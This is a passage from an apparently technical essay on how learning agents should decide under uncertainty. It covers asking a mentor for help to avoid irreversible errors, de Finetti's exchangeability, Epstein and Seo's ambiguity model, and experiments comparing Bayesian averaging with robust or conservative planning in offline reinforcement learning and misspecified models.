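An agent can also avoid traps with help from someone who knows where they are. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* proves a regret bound for an agent that can hand decisions to an advisor, assuming a finite set of possible environments, each with finitely many states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to infinitely many states. Its agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions,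 both its regret per step and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help go to zero.

Small risks add up over many steps, so *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives an algorithm for which the total chance of catastrophe, not only the average chance per step, goes to zero.

### The cases are alike

Repetition helps an agent only if past cases tell it something about later ones. A distribution is *exchangeable* if it gives a sequence of outcomes the same probability in any order. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a distribution over an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is an average of distributions under which the outcomes are independent and follow one common law. For the odd bits, the probability of a particular sequence with s ones and n − s zeros is then

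∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(n−s) dμ(θ),

where θ is the unknown frequency of ones and μ is a prior over it.

Averaging over completions is much easier for an agent that considers the order of the odd bits irrelevant. It needs a prior over only one number, the long-run frequency of ones, instead of over an infinite-dimensional set. If that prior gives some probability to every range of frequencies, its influence fades as the agent sees more odd bits. After 600 ones in 1,000 odd bits, Laplace's rule gives the next odd bit a probability of 0.5998 of being a one, and a prior worth ten imaginary tosses, half of them ones, gives 0.5990, so an agent using either takes B.

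The agent can test exchangeability by comparing the actual order with random reorderings. When the runs double in length, the first 31 odd bits contain 21 ones and ten zeros in only five runs. Random reorderings contain about 14.5 runs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so five is strong evidence that order matters. Passing such a test is weaker evidence that order doesn't matter, because the agent can test only the patterns it thinks of.

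Exchangeable cases are not generally independent, and treating them as if they were can give the wrong average. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of a process that pays 1 on each step until it ends. After each step, it continues with an unknown probability X, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose each step's payoff counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If X is fixed, the process is worth 1/(1 − 0.9X), which averages about 2.56. If X is redrawn at every step, the process is worth only 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82. An agent that uses the average probability of 1/2 at every step gets the second answer, and would wrongly refuse to pay 2 for a process with a fixed X. The shortcut is tempting because averaging over several models with fixed transition probabilities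 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

Epstein and Seo (2014), in *De Finetti meets Ellsberg*, question exchangeable priors more fundamentally. They separate experiments that are *indistinguishable* to the agent from experiments that are *identical*. Suppose there are many urns, each with 100 red or blue balls, and the agent has the same information about all of them. It has no reason to care how the urns are numbered, but their contents may still differ. Every urn might contain forty red balls, forty blue balls, and twenty more whose colors vary from urn to urn. The chance of drawing red is then between 0.4 and 0.6 for each urn.

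Two gambles each use a fair coin to choose a bet. In the first, the coin chooses between red and blue from the first urn, which wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains. In the second, it chooses between red from the first urn and blue from the second. If the first urn has forty red balls and the second has sixty, this wins with probability only 0.4. An agent that worries about differences between the urns can reasonably prefer the first gamble. But under any single exchangeable prior, blue is equally probable in both urns, so both gambles win with probability 1/2. Adding hypotheses about how the urns differ doesn't change this, as long as the prior treats the urns alike.

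Epstein and Seo instead let the agent put a prior on intervals, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and take the worst case over the urns within each interval. An infra-Bayesian agent combines averages and worst cases in the same way. The agent can choose the weights by asking what it would pay for bets on long-run frequencies, such as a bet that the frequency of red never settles below 0.4.

In one of their applications, a government must decide whether to build a small or a large airport. The right choice depends on which airlines will serve each route. On some routes the airlines' game has several equilibria, and economic theory doesn't determine which one they will play. The government can learn about costs and profits from data on other routes. But if it doesn't understand how the airlines arrive at an equilibrium, it may not be able to predict what they will do on the next route, even with unlimited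 data.

How much harm these differences do depends on how the next case is chosen. If the agent picks the next urn at random from the same collection, the average frequency of red is a good guide even though the urns differ. If someone else picks it, the chance of red could be 0.4 when the average is 0.5.

### Experiments with averaging and robust planning

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares averaging with caution for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Such data constrain the results only of the actions they contain. The usual approach is to penalise actions outside the data, which approximates worst-case planning.

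Their simplest test has two slot-machine arms, but the data cover only one, which pays with probability 0.5. They trained a group of models on these data, and the models' disagreement was about ten times as large on the unseen arm as on the familiar one. A cautious agent, given a large enough penalty for disagreement, always chose the familiar arm. An agent that averaged over the models tried the unseen arm and then kept whichever arm seemed better. Over 100 pulls, it did slightly worse than the cautious agent when the unseen arm was worse, and clearly better when the unseen arm was better. The test suits averaging because a bad pull loses little and the agent can switch back.

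They then built a practical version called NEUBAY and ran it on 33 datasets from two standard benchmark collections. Overall, it performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new best results on seven datasets. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data that covered a moderate range of actions. The agent trained on imagined sequences of several hundred steps, and versions with short sequences failed because they overestimated the value of their actions. NEUBAY ends an imagined sequence when its models' predictions differ too much, so it doesn't average over every possibility the data leave open.

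Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, studied decisions made with a wrong model. All their methods optimize for the worst case over a set of distributions, so the study doesn't test plain averaging directly. Some methods build this set around the forecast of an ordinary Bayesian posterior, while the new method uses a posterior that is less sensitive to outliers. In one task, a seller decides how much stock to order from 20 past observations of demand, with costs of 8 and 3 per unit for the two kinds of error. They repeated each experiment 100 times, with 0%, 10% or 20% of the training data contaminated.

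Without contamination, the sets based on the ordinary posterior did better than the new method. With 10% or 20% contamination, the new method gave the best trade-off between the average cost and its variance. It had the same advantage under contamination in a second task, dividing money among five assets after 100 observations. In an illustration with 20% outliers, the true distribution was at a KL divergence of 0.38 from the ordinary posterior's forecast, and a badly wrong one was at only 0.18. Any set wide enough to include the true distribution therefore also included the wrong one.

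They also tested a model that assumed a single peak in demand when there were two. The ordinary posterior fell between the peaks, and results improved as the sets around it grew. A set of zero width around the posterior's forecast amounts to averaging, so this is some evidence that caution helps when the model has the wrong shape. But a method that used the data without any model had lower average costs than the new method in most of these tests.

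An agent could also begin cautiously and move towards averaging as it learns, as *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) recommends. One obstacle is computing plans for the stages in between. Benyamine and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of rules, dynamic programming, the standard way of building a long plan from one-step choices, works only if the agent values its uncertainty about transition probabilities by the average, the worst case or the best case, so intermediate rules need other methods.

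Another difficulty is knowing when an agent can be less cautious. In *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, the agent's range of probabilities shrinks as its posterior concentrates, until it chooses as an averaging agent would. But a posterior can also concentrate on a false hypothesis, as it did on Q in the copying-bits example. The model therefore treats misspecification separately, by also allowing for distributions close to the agent's own in KL divergence.
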